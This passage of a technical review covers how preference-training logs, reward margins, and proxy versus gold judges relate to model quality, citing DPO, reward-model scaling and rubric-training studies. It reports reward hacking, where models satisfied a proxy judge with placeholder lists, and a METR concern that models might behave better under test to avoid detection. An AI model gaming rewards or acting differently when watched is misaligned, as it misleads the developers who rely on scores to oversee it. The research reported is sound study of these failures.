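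On summaries of Reddit posts, people cared most about keeping the intent of the original, and length came fifth. Length ranked first for GPT-4o, as it did on the study's two other tasks. In one example, GPT-4o's grade-5 summary had 93 words and mentioned that the writer had moved to a "Midwest hometown", but people preferred its 61-word grade-3 summary. The rank correlation between the two rankings of ten factors was 0.156, which means they agreed on the order of 26 of the 45 pairs of factors.

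When GPT-4o judged existing summaries instead of writing its own, the correlation was 0.822, which means its order of priorities matched people's on 41 of the 45 pairs. All six models matched people's priorities more closely when judging summaries than when writing them. A developer who tested only whether a model could recognize good answers would overestimate how well its own answers reflected those priorities. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the judging test uses the same summaries that people rated and the writing test uses new ones.

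Agreement on factors doesn't guarantee agreement on answers either. When one version of Tülu 2.5 acted as a judge, its factor preferences had a correlation of 0.644 with people's, but it picked the same summary as they did only 52% of the time. PROFILE scores each factor separately, so it can't separate a model's preference for length from a preference for the extra facts that longer answers contain. The regression that Revel and colleagues used on reward models at least holds the other measured features constant.

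Oh and colleagues tried to use the gap between judging and writing to improve Tülu 2.5. They had the model rank its own summaries and then fine-tuned it on the rankings, which raised the correlation for its writing from 0.111 to 0.156. This amounts to one more pair of factors in the right order, though they call the improvement significant. Fine-tuning on summaries that people preferred lowered the correlation to −0.111.

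An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), notes that models' priorities can differ from people's even when their overall performance looks strong. PROFILE can therefore explain part of a score, such as a win rate that depends on length, but it can't identify which data or training stage made the model write at length. Oh and colleagues describe their work as post-hoc and propose that future research use the factors as training signals.

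### The case for judging answers

There is a good argument for evaluating only a model's answers. Its reward margins and activations affect users only through those answers. On this view, a model should be judged by how well it answers, whether its training looked odd or smooth, and a measure taken during training is useful only if it predicts what users will get.

Many of the remedies above also work by collecting more or better answers. A developer can report win rates by group, sample several answers to each prompt, follow users for longer, and test under realistic conditions. When a developer is choosing between two finished models for a known purpose, a large sample of such answers is better evidence than anything in the training logs.

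The argument is weaker when the tested answers may not represent the ones users will receive. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, wrote that it could become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

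Judging answers is also not enough for a developer who has to repair a model or find out whether an earlier checkpoint was better. OpenAI concluded from GPT-4o's answers that the April update was a mistake. To explain the mistake, it had to go back to its reward signals, and even with full access to the training process it offered only an "early assessment" of how those signals had combined.

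## What the logs of a preference-training run show

Every DPO run produces a log. The software calculates rewards, margins and accuracy from the probabilities it already computes for the loss, which takes almost no extra computation. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, lists these metrics as standard log entries. The last two columns of the table below are rules of thumb.

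| Entry | How the software computes it | Healthy curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ over recent pairs | Falls from 0.69, on held-out pairs as well | Held-out loss rises, or training loss is near 0 early on |
| Chosen reward | Average of $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_c)$ | Rises, or drifts down slowly | Falls almost as fast as the rejected reward |
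| Rejected reward | Average of $\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_r)$ | Falls | Rises almost as fast as the chosen reward |
| Reward margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Grows, then levels off | Keeps growing after accuracy has leveled off |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Climbs from about 50% over much of the run | Nears 100% almost at once |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient before clipping (the cap on the size of an update) | Fairly steady | Swings widely or drops to zero |

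walkinglabs' online course *2.2 Training Metrics* gives an example of a normal start, in which the loss falls from 0.68 to 0.60 between steps 5 and 15 and the average margin grows from 0.03 to 0.34. If every pair had a margin of 0.34, the loss would be 0.54. The actual loss is higher because a negative margin adds more to the loss than an equally large positive margin takes away. The average margin can therefore be high even when the model gets some pairs badly wrong.

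Training packages also scale these numbers differently. In a sample log from Thinking Machines, an AI company, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, but the printed margin is 0.0021, a tenth of the difference. The printed loss of 0.684 fits a margin of about 0.02 but is too low for 0.002. Developers should check the scaling before comparing logs from two packages.

Hugging Face's list doesn't include KL divergence or answer length. To measure either, a developer has to pause at a checkpoint and sample new answers from the model, because ordinary DPO doesn't generate any. KL divergence rises in any run that changes the model, so a rise isn't a warning on its own. Steadily growing length is more suspicious. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer throughout training, even after their win rate stopped improving.

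### Whether the log predicts win rate

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared three objectives, which differ in how they treat the margin $m$:

| Objective | Loss for one pair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | A larger margin always lowers the loss |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The loss grows when the margin is above 1 as well as below it |
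| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1 |

For each objective and model size they tried seven values of $\beta$. A low $\beta$ means a loose constraint on KL divergence. Each run made one pass over the data. At four intermediate checkpoints and at the end, a GPT-4 judge compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

Under loose constraints, most runs of the largest model reached their highest win rate after about 25% of the data. The win rate then fell while KL divergence kept rising, so finishing the epoch produced a worse model than stopping at that point would have. Across values of $\beta$, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this curve well.

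The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept KL divergence lower than the other two objectives did, and the largest model showed little or no decline with it. DPO and SLiC also produced a similar rise and fall when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's preference data, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries.

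The log showed little of this. With DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. With IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models fit the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, neither accuracy nor loss predicted win rate. Developers usually choose between checkpoints of one model, so a correlation that exists only across model sizes doesn't help them.

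Some of this could be noise. A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which would weaken any correlation. But noise alone would not make so many runs peak early and then decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which depends only on the answers in the pairs and so doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose there are three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. A model that writes A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10% has the same loss as one that writes A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%, even though no rater saw C. The team confirmed the effect with a small network that chose sequences of actions and learned from a single preference. All three objectives moved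 substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

Length is one of the simple features that models carry over to new answers. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-probability ratio of the models' own answers on length and found that length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under tighter constraints. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimizing, so a developer can't rely on length alone as a warning.

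### Results on newer models

Two of the same researchers returned to the question with newer models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate the answers. They compared plain DPO with five variants that treat strong and weak preferences differently. Two of these learn from comparisons between preferences. If the difference between answers A and B is greater than that between C and D, the loss pushes the margin of the first pair above that of the second. A large reward model, UltraRM, judged the results:

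| Variant of DPO | Reward accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Target margin taken from the ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by the difference in ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, drawn at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, each pair equally represented | 80.0% | 57.8% |

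The variant with by far the highest accuracy came third on win rate, and the one that came first had the lowest accuracy by a small margin. The 80% model did better on pairs with answers of similar quality and worse on pairs with a clear difference. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to noisy labels on the close pairs. Reward accuracy counts every pair equally, so it can rise when a model gets many unimportant pairs right and some important ones wrong.

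A second experiment used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the preferences and only 5,000 pairs for training. The weighted loss had the highest accuracy (64.0%) but won only 50.7% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the random variant had an accuracy of 63.0% and won 62.2%. The judge, UltraRM, is a weak point in both experiments because it was also trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample. The random variant also ranked first on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, compared with 12.3% for the variant with 80% accuracy. These results compare different training methods. The evidence on checkpoints within a single run still comes mostly from Pythia models, including the finding by Chen, Malladi and colleagues that win rate can fall while ranking accuracy rises.

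### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The margin grows whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. That can happen when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls faster. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Reference model | Result 1 | Result 2 |
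|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Rejected answer | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| All other answers | 60% | 56% | 89% |
| Chosen reward | 0 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two results have the same loss, margin and accuracy. Only the separate rewards show that the chosen answer became twice as likely in one case and half as likely in the other. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected answers less likely rather than chosen answers more likely.

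A falling chosen reward is often to be expected. Developers commonly train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so these resemble the answers it would write itself. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average chosen reward is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_c)\big] \approx -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

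A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as the model moves away from the reference model in any direction. In their runs, win rates rose at first as the chosen reward fell, and dropped only after it had fallen past a certain point, which the log doesn't show.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain the fall through the gradients. Let $g_c$ be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to raise the log-probability of the chosen answer fastest, and $g_r$ the same for the rejected answer. An update moves the parameters along $w_c\,g_c - w_r\,g_r$, where the weights $w_c$ and $w_r$ depend on the objective. For very small steps on a single pair, the two log-probabilities change at these rates:

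$$\text{chosen: } w_c\|g_c\|^2 - w_r\,(g_c\cdot g_r), \qquad \text{rejected: } w_c\,(g_c\cdot g_r) - w_r\|g_r\|^2$$

The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ is usually positive, because changes that make one answer to a prompt more likely tend to make the other more likely too. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer therefore usually lowers that of the chosen one as well.

Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their inner product is 1.6. DPO always weights the two sides equally. If both weights are 1, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one at 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin therefore grows at a rate of 1.8 (before multiplying by $\beta$), even though the chosen answer becomes less likely.

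### When the fall does harm

Researchers call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement." Whether it does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. In the second result in the table above, the total probability of the other answers rose from 60% to 89%. Users lose nothing if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but if they are worse, the model has deteriorated even though its margin grew.

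The gains also tend to go to answers that are already likely, which Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits. An update that only pushes one option down raises each other option's logit in proportion to its own current probability. If three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, pushing down the third with a step size of 1 changes them to 71%, 26% and 3%. The second option loses probability even though its logit rises, because the first option's logit rises more. If the second option is the chosen answer and the first is a bland reply that appears in no preference pair, the update mostly helps the bland reply. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, so the squeezing effect does harm only where that upward push is too weak to offset it.

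Chen, Wu and colleagues derive a range for the ratio $w_c/w_r$ within which the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise. They call it the disentanglement band. With $\kappa$ for the cosine, it is

$$\kappa\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \;\le\; \frac{w_c}{w_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

In the example, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both answers fall. Above 2.5, both would rise. At a ratio of 2, with a weight of 2 on the chosen answer and 1 on the rejected one, the chosen answer rises at a rate of 0.4 and the rejected one falls at 0.8. The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike, so it is narrowest for pairs of very similar answers.

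A developer can log the band during training, using only the gradients of the model's output layer to save time. Reward calibration, proposed by Chen, Wu and colleagues, rescales the two sides at each step to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. The method lengthened a training run on Mistral 7B from about 11 hours to 11.4.

Calibration's effect on quality is less clear than its effect on the curves. The largest gain for DPO was on Mistral 7B, where the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 24.3 without calibration to 36.4 with it. This 12-point gain is doubtful until someone explains an odd match in the uncalibrated scores. On three of the tests, the uncalibrated DPO model's scores equal, to two decimal places, those of a run with another objective, DDRO, that had collapsed and solved no school mathematics problems. On the other three tests, the DPO model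 scored as well as models that had not collapsed, including 37.6% on the same mathematics problems.

Calibration added only 0.5 points to DPO's average on Qwen2.5 7B, and it hardly changed the objectives that already trained well on Mistral. The best evidence that it improves answers comes from Pythia 2.8B, where DPO with calibration had a 70.6% win rate over DPO without it, with a DeepSeek model as judge. DDRO collapsed even though it has separate terms for the chosen and rejected answers, so having separate terms doesn't guarantee a stable run.

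### The logs of CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) published the logs of two DPO runs and described what the logs did not show. The runs were part of adapting two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. Supervised fine-tuning had sharply lowered both models' benchmark scores and caused them to leave the reasoning section empty in some sampled answers, 64.5% for the 8B model and 13.2% for the 30B model.

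Cheng and colleagues used DPO to try to fix this. For each prompt, they sampled four answers from the model itself and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them. They combined these scores with the lengths of the answer and its reasoning, and with whether the reasoning was in Cantonese. They then paired a high-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a low-scoring answer, as the rejected one. This gave 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B model.

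The 8B model's accuracy on held-out pairs reached 98.5% at step 100, 14% of the way through the epoch, and rose only 0.7 points over the rest of the run. The 30B model's accuracy leveled off at 92.6%. The smaller model's pairs were far easier, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it learned its preferences better. In 88.1% of its pairs, one answer had a reasoning section and the other did not, compared with 1.3% of the 30B model's pairs. The smaller model could rank most of its pairs correctly by checking whether the reasoning section was empty.

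The separate rewards showed how the runs differed. Both models' chosen rewards reached about 95 within the first fifth of the epoch, but the 8B model's rejected reward fell to −75.9, while the 30B model's stayed positive and settled at 22.6. The 30B model had made its rejected answers more likely as well as its chosen ones, which makes sense when both answers in a pair are well-formed and differ only in score.

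The gradient norms fit this explanation. The 30B model's norm stayed near 50 throughout. The 8B model ranked every pair in its training batches correctly by step 50 of 724. After that, its gradient norm varied by four orders of magnitude and was logged as zero at some steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the 8B model's steps carried no information. Only answers from an early checkpoint could confirm that the later steps were unnecessary, because a few difficult batches can still change a model.

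According to Cheng and colleagues, both runs would count as successful if judged by these curves alone. The 8B model's average on a Cantonese benchmark rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost, and its reasoning sections were no longer empty on any of eight test prompts. The 30B model gained only 2.3 points, nearly all on one English test. DPO also made it more likely to ignore the benchmark's instruction to answer with only the letter of the right option. The share of answers that complied fell from 70% to 10%. On questions about Hong Kong law, 29 of its 84 answers didn't begin with a letter, so the automatic scoring couldn't read them properly.

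The selection of pairs caused this by favoring longer answers and requiring the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. In the 30B model's data, chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and rejected ones 880, excluding the reasoning. None of the published curves tracked the length of new answers, which could have shown that they were growing. Finding that the model ignored the instruction, however, required reading the answers or testing for it.

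The logs from the project's other training stages were misleading too. When Cheng and colleagues continued the 30B model's pre-training on Cantonese text at several learning rates, a run with a final loss of 1.52 scored slightly below the original model on the benchmark, while the run that scored highest had a loss of 1.66. In the later reinforcement-learning stage, the first attempt with the 30B model reached a higher validation reward than any later one. Over the same period, the model's entropy, a measure of how much its choice of tokens varies, fell by 82%. They abandoned that attempt and released a model from a run in which entropy had risen by 28%.

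### Comparing the margin with a target

A logged margin has no target. The 8B Cantonese model's log shows that its pairs were far apart, but not how far apart they should have been. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, take the target from a separate reward model. If DPO reached its exact optimum, the implicit reward margin of every pair would equal the margin under the reward being optimized. The distance still to go is what they call alignment potential:

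$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big|, \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is SimPO's, because DPO's is zero for every answer before training starts. A pair scores high if its two answers have very different reward model scores but almost the same implicit reward.

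Alignment potential reconciles two earlier rules for choosing training pairs, which often disagree. One is to choose pairs with a large margin under the reward model, and the other is to choose pairs with a small implicit margin. If both margins are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second drops it. Alignment potential is low for such a pair because the model has already learned the preference. It is also low if both margins are small, because there is little to learn.

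The absolute values protect against the reward model's mistakes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the gap would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, and the mislabeled pair would have been among the first selected. With absolute values, the gap is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs selected with absolute values than on pairs selected without them.

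This protection also gives low scores to some useful pairs. When the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, the language model has a lot to learn from the pair, but the pair gets the same low score.

To test the metric, Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of a dataset of about 60,000 pairs and trained two models on that subset with SimPO. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were higher than after training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone helped less.

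They also used alignment potential to filter new pairs, for which the language model wrote both the prompts and the answers. Gemma scored 2.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.4 higher on Arena-Hard when trained on 30,000 selected pairs than when trained on all 60,000 ordinary ones. The benefit depended on the training objective. When Llama's training set grew from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs, choosing the additional pairs by alignment potential instead of taking more ordinary ones added 8.0 points on AlpacaEval with SimPO, but less than 0.2 with DPO.

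Huang and colleagues prove that always training on the pairs with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes ideal learning rates and a known true reward, and uses a version of the gap without the protection against bad labels. In practice the developer also has to tune $\beta$, which puts the two margins on a common scale. The metric ranks pairs by the reward model's margin alone as $\beta$ approaches zero, and by the implicit margin alone when $\beta$ is very large.

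Alignment potential depends on the current model, so it changes as training proceeds. In runs with several rounds, Huang and colleagues recomputed it before each round and used it to select new pairs. Llama's scores improved with each round and stayed above those from training on ordinary pairs.

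## Reward that rises while quality falls

The log of a reinforcement-learning run reports the average reward of new answers from the model, which an ordinary DPO log does not. The updates are designed to raise that average, so it nearly always rises, even when over-optimization is making the answers worse.

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training prompts but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimized model can score well on new prompts too, but its score no longer reflects quality. Testing on held-out prompts, the usual check for overfitting, therefore doesn't reveal over-optimization. Instead, the developer needs to compare two scores at each checkpoint: the one that training optimizes (the proxy score) and a more trusted one that training never uses (the gold score).

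Lambert describes an early experiment from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then used one of the reward models to train a language model. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model no longer came with higher scores from the other.

### A reward model in place of people

Plotting such curves with human raters would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling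 or PPO without a KL penalty.

They measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ the decline that eventually overtakes it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

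| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a KL divergence of 54.6, the model is no better than before training, and further training makes it worse. In general, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

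Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for all of them, while $\beta$ fell smoothly with size. If $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20, and its height would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the reward model also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

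The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model. It only limited how far the model moved, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold score falls, rather than just rising more slowly than the proxy, only if the reward model's errors grow as the language model moves away from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but not at the lengths the language model eventually reaches. Independent noise would not cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls.

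Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the experiment with judge models and creative writing. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose the better story from each pair that the current model had just written, and DPO trained the model on their choices. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, provided gold ratings every ten steps. Training with larger judges generally produced stories with higher gold ratings.

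In one run with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the model's gold rating peaked at 803 points, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a model trained with an untrained version of the same judge was at 542, although its peak had been lower. Which judge looks better therefore depends on when the models are compared. With reasoning judges, larger language models also peaked earlier, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect, but they measured how far training had gone by KL divergence rather than steps.

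### Two judges during rubric training

Many developers now use a rubric instead of a reward model for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the usual age range". A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise.

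Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GRPO with rewards from GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, they had the current model answer prompts from a different benchmark and graded each answer twice, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much, so it is too expensive for grading every training answer but not for periodic tests. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and rubrics written by physicians. The science test used 368 ResearchQA prompts that were not in the training data.

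They tracked the gold score and three other quantities:

- The proxy-gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects.
- The in-domain reward is the proxy judge's score on the training prompts, which shows whether the model is still learning what the reward asks for.

If all criteria have equal weight, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the gold judge accepts. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of the positive criteria and the gold judge 48.7%. Only the proxy judge accepted 41.5% of them, and only the gold judge accepted 2.5%, so the difference is 39 points. The proxy judge's mistakes were almost all in the model's favor. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards,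 also concludes that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting too much. (Readers may meet the gap with its sign reversed: Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the proxy reward from the true one.)

On the medical test, the gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and was about 21 points lower by step 600. The in-domain reward stayed near its ceiling, averaging 98.0% and 94.8% over the last 200 steps in the two runs, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed both declines.

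The science decline is stronger evidence than the medical one. The medical score fell only about three points from its peak, and that peak is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about thirty measurements. The science decline is far too large for this to explain it.

### Training on part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues suspected that a fixed rubric rewards shortcuts. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a model can score points on many prompts by starting every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three, while testing uses the full rubric.

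Dropout must remove the same criteria from all the answers that GRPO compares for a prompt, or their rewards wouldn't be comparable. On average, dropout only rescales an answer's advantage, and GRPO's normalization mostly undoes that. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the variance of the lead is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less reliable signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

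The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All columns except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Run | Peak gold score | Gold score | Proxy-gold gap | Overclaim | In-domain reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
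| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks, and it slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16.4 points. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse average than the full rubric, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer. POW3R, which instead gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ, scored 27.0, also below the full rubric.

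Some of the smaller gains may be chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric, so the reported 3-point gain comes from the better run. Given a 3-point difference between runs of the same setup, the 2-point gain on medicine isn't convincing, though the 7-point gain on science at 8 billion parameters is.

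The same two runs also weaken the case for a variant called block dropout, which removes similarly worded criteria together. The idea is sound, because if two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes the requirement only 25% of the time, while dropping them together removes it 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout beat ordinary dropout at every model size on both tasks, but for the 4-billion-parameter medical model they compare it with the worse of the two ordinary runs. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout 26.2.

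### Whether the gold judge is at fault

Yang and colleagues treat the diverging curves as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to satisfy the proxy judge without writing better answers. They argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would not explain the decline, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. If the gold judge were 10 points too strict throughout, the true medical scores would still fall, from 41.2% at the peak to about 38% later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that if the proxy differed from true quality only by a constant, it would rank all answers correctly, and choosing the highest-scoring of several answers could not systematically lower their quality.

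The argument fails if the gold judge's errors change as the model's answers change. Suppose true quality stays at 60% throughout training, but the gold judge scores answers in list form 20 points too low. If the share of such answers grows from 10% to 90%, the gold score falls from 58% to 42%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and made two further checks. They first compared the judges' verdicts on each criterion at step 600. Compared with the dropout runs, the full-rubric runs had lost the most on criteria that require substance. The 8-billion-parameter model met 44.0% of the medical criteria on awareness of the patient's context when trained with half the criteria dropped, and 31.3% when trained with the full rubric. On communication criteria, the figures were almost equal, at 35.9% and 35.4%. If the gold judge had only marked down a style of writing, the full-rubric model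 should have scored noticeably lower on communication too.

Late in training, the full-rubric model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science task every answer reached the length limit. The model's entropy was also lower than with dropout.

The second check is more persuasive because the first still relies on the gold judge's verdicts, whereas placeholder lists are bad answers however a judge scores them. But neither check shows how much of the 21-point fall is real. To find out, people would have to grade answers from around steps 200 and 600 without knowing which step each answer came from.

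*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger gold standard, a panel of three judge models from different companies that graded each criterion. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts. The panel agreed with the experts about as much as human experts agree with each other in published studies. However, the experts graded only answers by GPT-4 models, and the judges might make different errors on answers from late in a training run.

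Raychev and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of stories written by people, which doesn't establish that it can judge stories by a heavily trained model. In one setting, 94% of the outputs began with the same line when the gold rating was at its peak. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories to check one of the study's main findings, and split them 42 to 38.

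Tasks with known answers avoid the problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and compared its proxy reward with its accuracy. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A judge's preferences can't explain the loss of accuracy, so over-optimization is real. Its size is still uncertain on open-ended tasks, where the gold score comes from another model.

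### When both scores rise

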